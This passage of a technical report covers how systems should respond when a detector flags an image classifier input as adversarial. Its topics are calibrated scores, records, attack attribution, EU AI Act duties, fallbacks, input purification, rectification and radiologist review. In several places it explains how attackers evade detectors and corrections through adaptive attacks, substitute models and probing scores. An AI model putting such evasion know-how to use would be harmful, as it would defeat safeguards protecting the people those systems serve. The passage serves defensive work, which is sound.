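The suspicion score should be calibrated, so that about 2.9% of inputs with a score of 2.9% are attacks. The operator can calculate it from the detector's raw score with the formula from the previous section. If the raw score is 300 times more common among attacks than among ordinary faces, and one attempt in 10,000 is an attack, the probability is 2.9%. If an attack is under way and 7% of attempts are adversarial, the same raw score gives a probability of 96%. The record therefore includes the assumed base rate, so that later readers can redo the calculation. The factor of 300 comes from test attacks, so it may be badly wrong for a new kind of attack.

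The label can also be provisional instead of withheld, which means the downstream system may use it only for steps that do no harm if the label is wrong. Software that orders the reading queue for mammograms could use a provisional "suspicious" label to move an image forward, but it should not use a provisional "not suspicious" label to move one back, because that could delay a diagnosis.

An expired flag must not release the label. If the gate opened after the five minutes, an attacker would only have to wait. Here the attempt ends when the flag expires, and the gate stays shut.

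The checksum lets an investigator confirm that a stored image is exactly the one the classifier received. This matters because light compression often undoes an attack. If the archive saves the image as a smaller JPEG, the classifier may label the copy correctly, and the flag will look like a false alarm.

### What each recipient needs

From this record, the gate's controller needs only the "no answer" state, the fallback, the expiry and the identifier. A program that chooses between several responses, as the payment service in the previous section does, also needs the suspicion score.

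The guard is the user in this example, and needs a reason to doubt the classifier and something to do about it. A message such as "Face check inconclusive, possible disguise. Compare the person with the badge photo" provides both, unlike "Anomaly score 0.83". A radiologist might see "No software result for this image, possible alteration. Read it without the software and request the original from the scanner." OWASP also recommends telling users when a whole system may be unreliable or compromised, since a warning about one image gives them no reason to doubt the next. A later section covers how well people act on such messages.

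The security team needs the original image, the label the classifier would have given, the scores, the software versions and the earlier attempts from the same source. A search for an input that works often produces a series of nearly identical inputs with gradually rising confidence scores, according to OWASP, and a single record can't show this pattern. OWASP recommends tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has changed an entry. Since these logs contain people's faces, most staff should see only the identifier, and only a few investigators should have access to the images.

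The screen should tell the person in front of the camera very little. "Please try again or speak to the guard" is enough, and the message should be the same for a flagged face, a poor photograph and a face that isn't enrolled. If the screen displayed the suspicion score, an attacker could adjust his disguise until the score fell. An unusual delay can also reveal that the detector has fired, so the message should take equally long to appear in all three cases.

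OWASP similarly advises rounding the classifier's confidence or leaving it out, except where people need the number for their work, as in medical decision support. Even then, it recommends giving them no more detail than necessary. A radiologist who uploads an image herself is both sender and user, and her need to know when to doubt the result outweighs the small risk that she is the attacker.

Hiding the details of a warning only slows an attacker down. He can still make small changes to the input and see when the answer changes, or prepare the attack on a substitute model. It also leaves honest people, who are most of those flagged, without an explanation. An employee flagged because of a new haircut still needs a guard who can let them through the gate.

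### Naming the attack as well as detecting it

The example above leaves the attack type as "unknown". An early attempt to fill in this field was DeClaW, which Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues (2021) presented in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples*. Like the Bosch detector, it uses the values inside the classifier, but it summarises them first. A CIFAR-10 picture produces 40,960 values at the chosen layer. DeClaW compares them with the usual values for ordinary pictures and reduces them to 176 statistics, such as how many values are unusually low or high. A small second network then uses these statistics to label the picture "clean" or name the attack.

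Manohar-Alers and colleagues tested DeClaW with 11 attack methods. It classified 96% of adversarial pictures as attacks and 93% of clean ones as clean. It often mistook some methods for others, so the researchers merged the 11 into six groups. DeClaW then identified the right group about 93.5% of the time.

These groups don't fit an operator's needs very well. One group contains both the Square attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Square attack sends many inputs to the classifier, so an operator would look for the account that sent them. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the model's internals, which suggests that the attacker has a stolen copy or a substitute. DeClaW also separates BIM from PGD, though both follow the gradient in small repeated steps and would call for much the same response.

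DeClaW's 93% accuracy on clean pictures also means a false positive rate of 7%, so where attacks are rare, most of its warnings would be false. Naming a specific attack could make such a warning look more certain than it is.

Manohar-Alers and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about DeClaW. They argued that a company can keep the system secret, and that rebuilding it would take the training data as well as full access to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner's experiments with substitute models give reason to doubt that secrecy would help for long.

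Two papers from 2021 also addressed this problem. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* used one network to detect an attack, name it and estimate its settings. In tests with one common classifier, the network identified the method and settings correctly in 76% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the attack, but it also mislabelled 13.6% of ordinary pictures as attacks. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* avoided such false alarms by assuming that the inputs were already known to be adversarial, which an operator usually doesn't know.

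Two years later, *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) still called it an open question whether one can identify the attack method from the altered picture. It warned that PGD and the Square attack, given the same budget and target, might leave indistinguishable changes. DeClaW put these two attacks in different groups, but only for one classifier and one dataset of small pictures.

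This work measures how often the attack is named correctly. There appears to be no published experiment in which knowing the name led to a better response, and Manohar-Alers and colleagues describe responses tailored to the attack as future work. Until such an experiment exists, a rougher description, such as "object in front of the camera", "altered file" or "series of similar attempts", is probably more useful in the record, because the security team can see from it where to look first.

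### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for "high-risk" AI systems. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. For the gate, the provider would be the company that makes the face recognition system, and the deployer would be the company that runs the building. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

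The amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains these duties:

| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. State the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in tests, and known circumstances that may affect them |
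| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Enable the people in charge to notice anomalies, beware of over-reliance, override the output and stop the system safely |
| 15(5) | Provider | Make the system resilient to tampering. Where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial inputs |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and serious incidents |
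| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |

Article 15(5), which covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", comes closest to requiring a detector. But it sets no detection rate, and because it says "where appropriate", a provider could argue that another measure suits its system better. None of the five articles explicitly requires a flag on an individual result. Arguably, a provider breaches Article 13 if its system detects a probable attack but passes on the label without a warning, because the deployer then can't interpret the label properly. Article 13's wording supports this reading but isn't conclusive.

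Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. The Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, so the rule probably doesn't cover a gate where employees look into a camera. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, determines whether such a gate is high-risk.

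These duties also largely do not apply to cars. Under Article 2, nearly all of the Act, including all five articles in the table, does not apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B of Annex I, which includes motor vehicles. Any similar requirements would have to come from vehicle law.

### When an attack becomes a reportable incident

Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents, so a flag alone does not trigger one. A serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An attack that the gate stops leads to none of these. A fraud that empties many accounts might be serious harm to property, but the definition sets no minimum loss.

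The deployer will often discover the incident first. It must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due within 15 days of either company becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer instead.

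Even before any harm occurs, the deployer must also suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A single doubtful flag would hardly be enough reason, but a confirmed way of fooling the system might be.

After an incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause, for example by retraining the classifier. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, so if software missed a cancer because somebody had altered the mammogram, medical-device law would normally apply instead.

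None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). According to Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, the duties for high-risk systems, including incident reports, now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Article 6(1) and Annex I. The later date would apply to mammogram software that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

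### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The 2025 terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, by Vassilev and colleagues, imposes no duties, but it gives companies common names for attacks, which helps when they exchange records. Its term for an input made to fool a deployed classifier, "evasion", covers almost everything a detector of adversarial inputs is meant to flag, so the "suspected attack type" field needs a more specific term.

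MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, is also voluntary. Its entry on adversarial input detection, which PromptRiskDB's *Technical* page reprints, advises operators to "detect and block" adversarial inputs and unusual queries, including queries that resemble earlier attacks or come from suspicious network addresses. As general advice this goes too far, since blocking every flagged input can do more harm than the attacks would. OWASP's more flexible advice ranges from logging to stopping the system, depending on how certain the detection is and how much harm could follow. OWASP also quotes a recommendation by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use tools that detect whether an input is adversarial.

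A buyer can make such guidance binding by writing it into a contract. For example, the owner of the office building could require a separate "no answer" state, a record with the fields shown above and access to the original images. Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its own duties. A company that sells a detector to the gate's manufacturer would be such a supplier. The article exempts most tools and components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, so a manufacturer that downloads an open-source detector may have nobody to ask what a flag means.

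## What an automated system can do with a flagged input

A program that receives a flag still needs a way to respond to it. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey of attacks on computer-controlled machines, found many publications on detection but relatively few on recovery, although every such machine has to undo or limit the effects of an attack after detecting it. An automated system can respond in several ways, and it can combine them.

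### Withholding the label and looking again

The first step is to withhold the label, so that the downstream system doesn't act on a probable error. The detector by Zhang and colleagues does only this, without trying to work out the right label. That is enough if nothing depends on a quick answer. For example, a program that sorts holiday photographs can leave one unsorted. But it fails if the attacker wanted the system to withhold the label, or if the downstream system waits indefinitely for an answer.

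Taking a new reading is often the next easiest step. It helps if the manipulation affected only the first reading. If somebody altered a mammogram on its way to the classifier, fetching the image from the scanner again provides an unaltered copy. But a sticker on a stop sign appears in every new image, so the system has to change something that the attacker doesn't control. A gate could prompt the person to turn their head or take off their glasses. A moving car's camera already captures each new image from a different distance and angle.

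New readings also give the attacker more attempts. Suppose a disguise gets past both the classifier and the detector 5% of the time. If the gate opens at the first unflagged match, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. After a flag, the gate should therefore require more evidence, such as three unflagged matches in a row. Three independent readings of the disguise would all get through about once in 8,000 tries. Real readings of the same disguise are similar, so the actual protection is weaker.

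### Asking another model or sensor

The system can also pass the flagged input to a backup model. Suppose the backup errs on 5% of ordinary inputs. It is tempting to conclude that it would catch 95% of the attacks that fool the main model. But the attacker selected these inputs because they fool a model of this kind, so they are more likely than ordinary inputs to fool the backup as well. If 40% of the inputs that fool the main model also fool the backup, then

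$$\text{share of errors prevented} = 1 - P(\text{backup fooled} \mid \text{main model fooled}) = 1 - 0.4 = 60\%$$

The difference can change what an operator should do. The payment service from the earlier example flags 36,100 faces a day, 100 of them attacks, and telephones the customer each time. It would like to skip the call when a backup model confirms the match. The backup confirms 34,200 of the honest customers and 40 of the attackers, so a confirmed match still has a 0.12% chance of being an attack. A call is worthwhile when that chance is above 0.072%, so the service should keep calling even when the backup confirms the match.

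If the backup caught 95% of attacks, only five attackers would remain among the confirmed matches. The chance would drop to 0.015%, and an hour's delay would be enough. An operator who relied on the 95% figure would save about $62,000 a day on calls but lose about $100,000 more to fraud.

When the two models disagree, the service shouldn't simply adopt the backup's answer, because 1,800 of the 1,860 flagged faces that the backup rejects belong to honest customers. But the service could call those 1,860 customers first, since 3.2% of them are attackers, compared with 0.28% of all flagged customers.

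An operator can measure the 40% figure by collecting inputs that fool the main model and counting how many also fool the backup. The result holds only for attackers who ignore the backup. An attacker who targets both models could push the figure towards 100%.

A check against a different kind of evidence, such as a map of stop signs, is usually harder to fool than a second model that looks at the same picture. But the map may be out of date, and some sensors don't collect the information needed. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can confirm that there is a flat board beside the road, but not what is printed on it.

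### Asking for a second factor or holding the transaction

An access system can ask for a second authentication factor, such as a PIN or a code sent to a phone. This works because someone who can imitate a customer's face may not have the customer's phone. It fails if the attacker has the second factor too. The New Jersey man who filed false unemployment claims knew his victims' birth dates and Social Security numbers, so security questions about them would not have stopped him.

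The two factors may also depend on each other. If a customer can register a new phone by passing the face check, anyone who fools the face check can also receive the code. The same problem arises with any procedure the service offers customers who have lost their phones, since attackers will try it too.

A payment system can also hold the transaction. Meanwhile, it can message the account holder or see whether more flags arrive from the same device. It should release the payment only after a confirmation, for example from a device that the customer registered well before the payment. If none arrives before the hold expires, the system should cancel the payment. Holds and cancellations will annoy some honest customers, especially those with an urgent bill, so the length of the hold matters.

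### Choosing the default

If none of this settles the matter in time, the system needs a default action. When the operator can estimate the probability of an attack and the harm it would do, the cost rule determines that action. Otherwise, a rougher method is to list what each action would do for every class the input might plausibly belong to, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least harmful. By this method, an office gate should stay shut, because at worst an employee has to wait for a guard, whereas opening it could let an intruder into the building.

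The following defaults are suggestions based on this method:

| Flagged input | Time available | Can someone undo the default? | Independent evidence | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to a platform | Minutes or hours | Yes, by publishing it late | The account's history, a reviewer | Hold it unpublished |
| Program file | Until somebody tries to run it | Usually, by restoring the file | The publisher's digital signature, a test run on an isolated computer | Quarantine it |
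| Face at a gate | Seconds | Usually, by letting the person in later | A badge, a PIN, a guard | Refuse entry, but never block the way out |
| Mammogram | Hours or days | Yes | The original scan, a radiologist | Read it without the software |
| Traffic sign | About a second | Often not | A map, signs seen earlier | Slow down and keep the last reliable sign on record |

The time available to respond to a flagged input varies more between systems than the time allowed for detection. Zhang and colleagues allow a detector tens of milliseconds in a car and hundreds on a moderation platform or at a biometric gate. Once an input is flagged, the platform can hold the upload for an hour, but the car has to act immediately.

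Even the mild defaults can sometimes do harm. Holding an upload for an hour does little harm if it is a holiday video, but more if it is a flood warning. Quarantine keeps a file but moves it to where it can't run, so it is much easier to undo than deletion. But quarantining part of the software a hospital is using could stop the hospital's computers. For such files, the safer default may be to block the new version and keep the old one running. Refusing someone entry is usually harmless at an office, but could be dangerous at a hospital ward if the person is a doctor on the way to an emergency.

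### Stopping in traffic

A safe state is one a machine can stay in for some time without the missing answer. A gate can stay shut, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a "safe-stop policy" for cars. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, object that stopping can be as hazardous as ignoring the sign, since the attacked sign might be a speed limit on a road where nobody expects a car to stop.

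Two recent failures of driverless taxis illustrate the danger, although neither involved an attack. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 Baidu taxis stopped in Wuhan because of what the police called a "system malfunction". Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw a message on the taxi's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The police reported no injuries.

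The other failure happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across about a third of the city. Waymo's taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to the company's statement in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). A fallback that works for one car may therefore fail when a whole fleet needs it. An attacker who could trigger flags in many cars at once might cause a similar jam.

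Slowing down is often a better first response. A car needs about 7 metres to stop from 20 mph, compared with 15 metres from 30 mph. If it first recognises a suspect sign from 30 metres away, it has about 2.6 seconds at 20 mph before it must brake to stop at the sign, compared with 1.1 seconds at 30 mph. Its camera can therefore take more than twice as many images before braking. If the car still can't identify the sign, it can stop somewhere suitable, such as a lay-by.

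This requires software that can drive for a while without the suspect classifier. The parts that keep the car in its lane and away from other vehicles may still work if the flag concerns one traffic sign, but they may not if it concerns the whole camera image. Caution also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. In the AD² experiments, the more cautious driving system's performance dropped less under occasional blurring, but it ran out of time on an ordinary route.

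### Detection without an effective recovery

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) measured how much detection helps when the fallback is weak, using injected faults rather than adversarial inputs. In their simulator, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal before its budget ran out. The faults corrupted the high-level commands, so that the car might skip a checkpoint or take a route that was too long, while each movement still looked safe. When a monitor rejected a command, the fallback kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

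Each method faced the same 108 runs with faults. These are the results without a monitor and with two of the monitors:

| Monitor | Faults detected | Missions completed | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Checks the current situation | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| Predicts the next few steps | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the current situation detected 41% of the faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, but the car completed no more missions than without it. The margin of error was about 9 percentage points, so a small benefit is possible. Tsai and Hariri explain that the monitor often triggered the fallback when the mission was already hard to save.

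The car also completed more missions when the better monitor looked further ahead, with 73% completed when the monitor predicted eight steps ahead and 52% when it predicted only one. But the monitor detected 75% of the faults that would later make the mission impossible when it predicted eight steps ahead, down from 97% with one step, so comparing the two versions by detection rate alone would have favored the worse one.

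Thirty missions still failed with the better monitor, even though the fallback activated in all of them. Only nine involved late or missing detection. The car drove unsafely in 24 of the 30, and 21 took place in dense traffic. An attacker could deliberately choose such moments, so the system may do worse under attack than these results suggest. A test of a detector in a deployed system should therefore count how often the system avoids harm, including when its fallback is least effective.

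### Cleaning or reconstructing the input

The responses described so far either go without an answer from the classifier or look for one from another source. Input correction instead tries to change the suspect input so that the classifier gives the label it would have given without the attack.

The simplest methods compress or blur the picture to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Later methods reconstruct the picture with a generative model trained on ordinary pictures. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach from models that predict a picture pixel by pixel (2017) to Defense-GAN (2018), which searches the pictures its generative model can produce for the one closest to the input. The classifier then labels this substitute. Since the model has learned to produce ordinary pictures, the substitute should lack the attacker's pattern, but it may also lack real details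 that the model can't reproduce.

Since 2022, many researchers have used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The correction works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the suspect picture, enough to drown out the attacker's pattern.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in steps.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

Adding too little noise leaves part of the attack in the input, but adding too much erases the object, and the model then replaces it with something plausible.

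Dou and colleagues use another clue, which is how a model reconstructs hidden patches of a picture from the others. For an ordinary picture, the model relies mostly on similar patches, but for an altered one it often relies on distant, unrelated patches. Their method adjusts the picture to reduce this effect. They report better results than earlier methods on four image collections, including under adaptive attacks.

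Cleaning can also damage ordinary inputs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this for AI agents that read a picture and act on it. These agents aren't strictly classifiers, though one of their tasks, choosing one of five products on a web page, is similar to classification. When the cleaning method first shrank photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, as many such methods do, the agent's accuracy at reading text in them fell by about 36 percentage points. When it cleaned them at their original size, accuracy fell by only 4 points. Shrinking might well erase a distant traffic sign too, because the sign takes up a small part of a large picture.

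On 60 shop pages with a visibly altered product photo, diffusion cleaning at the original size let the agent choose correctly 85% of the time. With simple methods that did no more damage to ordinary pages, the agent chose correctly at most 40% of the time. But the attacker in this test didn't know about the cleaning. The method combined four cleanings, each taking about a second on these pages, which is acceptable for an upload on hold but far too slow for a car.

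An attacker who knows how the system cleans its inputs can prepare for it. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attackers accounted for the compression, the rate rose to 53.3%. Diffusion cleaning is harder to test against such attackers because it is random and takes many steps. In the tests for *NADD* (2026), another diffusion method, the adaptive attacks averaged over 20 random runs, which required so much computation that the tests were limited to 512 images. The paper also warns that one way of calculating such attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is.

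### Re-attacking the flagged picture

Morimoto and colleagues propose a method, which they call rectification, that needs no generative model or extra training. It attacks the flagged picture again:

1. A detector flags a picture that the classifier labels, for example, "speed limit 60".
2. The rectifier calculates how to change each pixel so that the classifier becomes less sure of "speed limit 60".
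3. It changes the picture in that direction, going a little further each time, until the label changes.
4. It returns the new label, for example "stop".

The simplest version of the rectifier calculates the change with the same formula as the attack on the panda picture, but pushes the picture away from the suspected wrong label instead of the right one.

The method works because most attacks change a picture as little as possible. They stop just past the boundary between the right class and a wrong one, so another small change often returns the picture to the right class. The simpler detector by Zhang and colleagues also relies on this, but the rectifier uses the new label as well.

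Morimoto and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against seven attacks, two of which don't need access to the model's internals. An attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label. For each combination of attack and dataset, the researchers took 1,000 successfully altered pictures, and the rectifier recovered the right label for more than 91% of them, often more than 99%. It also recovered at least 97.9% of altered voice commands in a test with ten commands. In a rough comparison with older results on digits and CIFAR-10, JPEG compression recovered at most 40% of the labels, and a network trained to remove noise recovered between 45% and 76%.

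Targeted attacks were harder to undo. When a one-step attack aimed at the classifier's second-ranked class, the rectifier still recovered over 91% of the labels, but when it aimed at the fifth-ranked class, the rectifier recovered only 12% to 17%. The one-step attack makes large changes to the picture, which may end up far from its original class with a third class in between. The rectifier then returns that third class. The rectifier did better against three attacks that approached the fifth-ranked class in many small steps, recovering 76% to 95% of the labels. Nobody tested targets below fifth place, although an attacker could choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

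The researchers also didn't test an attack designed against the rectifier. An attacker who knew about it could push the picture deeper into the wrong class or place it next to another wrong class. The results for targeted attacks suggest this would often work. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. A correction method that worked against every attack within a budget would, combined with the classifier, be a classifier that resists all those attacks, and nobody has built one that does so for large budgets.

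### When to act on a corrected label

The rectifier assumes that every flagged input is adversarial. If the detector flags an ordinary picture, the rectifier keeps changing it until the classifier gives it a wrong label instead of the right one.

Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with A²D, a detector that measures how easily an attack can change a picture's label. In one setting on CIFAR-10, the combination labelled 88.8% of altered pictures correctly, but it mislabelled the 13.4% of ordinary pictures that the detector flagged. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, the combination would make about 150 correct labels wrong for each wrong label it corrected. The number of correct labels would rise only if more than about 13% of inputs were adversarial.

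A simple formula shows when the corrected label is the better guess. Let p be the precision of the flag, and c the share of attacks for which the correction recovers the right label. If the classifier is right about the ordinary inputs that the detector flags by mistake, the corrected label is more likely to be right than the original when

$$p\,c > 1 - p \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

When c is 90%, the flag's precision, p, must exceed about 53% for the corrected label to be a better guess than the original. When c is 15%, as for the one-step targeted attacks, p must exceed 87%. Even when the corrected label is the better guess, it may not be reliable enough to act on. If p is 68% and c is 90%, the corrected label is right 61% of the time and the original label 32%.

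With only two classes, a corrected label adds no information, because the rectifier always returns the other class. A flagged "harmless" file becomes "malicious", whatever it contains. This would be dangerous for access control, because a stranger whom the face matcher rightly rejects could deliberately set off the detector, and the "correction" would change "no match" to "match".

A system may act on a corrected label if this makes its behaviour more cautious and a mistake would do little harm. A car that reads a flagged sign as "speed limit 60" could slow down if the corrected label is "stop". If the map also shows a stop sign there, the car has good reason to stop at the line. It should not speed up because a correction turned "stop" into "speed limit 60". To act on corrected labels more widely, a system would need a precise flag and a correction method that has withstood serious adaptive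 attacks. Otherwise, the system should only pass the label to a reviewer, clearly marked as a guess.

### Dropping flagged items from an analysis

When nobody has to act on individual inputs, the simplest response is to drop the flagged ones. A researcher who classifies a million records to calculate an average can often do without some of them.

*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) tests this in particle physics, where classifiers sort records of particle collisions, called events. Physicists train these classifiers partly on simulated events. The researchers altered simulated events in ways that hardly affected the distribution of each measured quantity or the correlations between them. There is no attacker in this field, so the altered events stand for errors in the simulation that the usual checks would miss. On a task that involves finding signs of the Higgs boson,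 the changes fooled the classifier about 89% of the time. Altered events made for one network also fooled separately trained networks about 70% of the time, or slightly less. After a detector removed the events it recognised as altered, the share that fooled the classifier was 5% to 8%.

But the detector also removed ordinary events. In another task, distinguishing two kinds of particle jets, it removed about 20% of ordinary events at strict thresholds. These losses were not entirely random. When the researchers trained ten detectors separately, two, three or four of them flagged the same ordinary event more often than chance would explain. Such events probably have something in common, so dropping them can distort the result, whereas random losses would only make the analysis less precise.

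This distortion is called selection bias. Suppose a platform wants to know what share of this month's million uploads contains banned material, and the true figure is 2%. Its detector flags 3% of permitted uploads but 20% of banned ones, perhaps because people edit these more heavily. After dropping the flagged uploads, the platform would count 16,000 banned uploads among the remaining 966,600 and report 1.66%, even if its classifier made no errors on those.

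An analyst can limit this problem by running the calculation with and without the flagged items. If the results differ, the analyst can check a random sample of the dropped items by hand to see which kinds are missing and correct for them. Bechtle and colleagues also suggest comparing the share of flagged events in real and simulated data, since a difference may point to an error in the simulation. In their test, the average shares were nearly the same, though the ten detectors varied more on real events.

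## What users and human reviewers can do with a flagged input

Many automated responses end by passing the input to a person, such as a radiologist, a guard or a member of a fraud team. How much this helps depends partly on whether the person can recognise a manipulated input, which two studies have measured in radiologists.

### Spotting altered images by eye

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested both a classifier and radiologists on altered mammograms. They trained the classifier to detect cancer, and trained generative models to insert cancerous tissue into healthy images and remove it from cancerous ones. The classifier labelled 363 of 438 test images correctly, but altered versions of those 363 images fooled it in 251 cases (69.1%). Removing cancer fooled it in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting cancer fooled it in 209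 of 319.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. Next, they studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them. Finally, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
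|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

After the training, two readers recognised more altered images and the least experienced reader recognised fewer. The two most experienced readers became worse at recognising real images. One of them gained 14 percentage points on altered images but lost 16 on real ones, so she may have become more suspicious of all images. Taking longer didn't seem to help. The two slowest readers spent 100 and 136 minutes on the first mixed set and had the lowest overall accuracy, while the most accurate reader needed 51 minutes.

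Even the best reader's opinion is weak evidence when attacks are rare. Suppose a flagged mammogram has a 0.28% chance of being altered, the same chance as a flagged face at the payment service. Before training, the best reader called 71% of altered images and 6% of real ones fake. If she calls the flagged mammogram fake, the chance that it is altered rises to only about 3.2%.

The other study used synthetic images, which are made by a generator and, unlike adversarial images, may not fool any classifier. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real chest radiographs and 1,280 made by two general-purpose image generators. The radiologists correctly identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and 92.4% of the real ones. They identified only 34.0% of the synthetic images generated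 from a real radiograph of a healthy person. The study did not involve a classifier, so it shows only how well radiologists can tell real images from synthetic ones.

### Evidence the attacker did not control

A reviewer can sometimes judge an input correctly without noticing the alteration. A person still sees a panda in the altered panda picture, and a radiologist can still reach the right diagnosis from a mammogram with a faint adversarial pattern. Zhou and colleagues expected experts to catch such attacks because the classifier's answer wouldn't match what the image shows.

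This advantage disappears when the attacker changes the anatomy in the image. A radiologist who studies a mammogram with an inserted tumour may well see the tumour and wrongly agree with the classifier that the patient has one. Examining the same image more closely is therefore a weak check, because the attacker may have controlled everything in it.

Comparing a suspect image with a real one can help reviewers. Wang and colleagues took the synthetic images that each radiologist had missed and that were based on a real radiograph, showed each one beside a real radiograph, and asked which was synthetic. The radiologists chose correctly 79.1% of the time for one generator and 84.4% for the other. Guessing would give 50%, so this corresponds to recognising about 58% and 69% of the images and guessing on the rest. The test was easier than real work because the radiologists knew that exactly one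 image in each pair was synthetic.

Face recognition offers a closer parallel to a real attack. A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces so that both may be able to use the same passport. Some detectors examine only the suspect photograph, while others compare it with a live photograph taken under supervision. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) reports that the first kind often performs very poorly on morphs made with software it was not trained on. The second kind performs more consistently because it compares identities instead of looking for traces of particular software.

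A reviewer at a passport office can also search earlier applications for faces that match the submitted photograph. In an older report, NIST proposed looking at the two best matches. An ordinary photograph should closely match only the applicant's own earlier pictures, but a morph may also match a second person.

Earlier records help reviewers check a flagged input only if the attacker couldn't change them too. For example, last year's mammogram is poor evidence if the attacker had access to the whole archive.

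### A review procedure

The following steps would suit most cases in which the reviewer has at least a few minutes:

1. Set the classifier's label aside. The software should hide it, along with any markings that show where the classifier found something.
2. Judge the case independently. The reviewer writes down what the input shows and what action they would take.
3. Compare the input with earlier records, or obtain a fresh reading through a route that the attacker probably didn't control.
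4. Decide if this evidence settles the matter. Otherwise, defer the case to someone with more expertise or better evidence, and keep the safe default in place meanwhile.
5. Record the first judgement, the new evidence, the final decision and the reason for any change, together with the flag's identifier.

Suppose the software has flagged a mammogram, and a radiologist sees a mass in it that would normally lead to a biopsy. The previous year's image shows no mass. The mass could be a new cancer or an alteration, so she retrieves the original image from the scanner. If the mass appears there too, she proceeds as usual, unless there is reason to suspect the scanner. If it appears only in the archived copy, she uses the original for the diagnosis and sends both files to the security team.

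A driver who gets a warning about a traffic sign has no time for this. He can slow down and read the sign himself, which works against stickers and faint patterns that leave the sign readable to people, but not if the warning comes too late or someone has put up a convincing false sign.

### How a wrong label influences the reviewer

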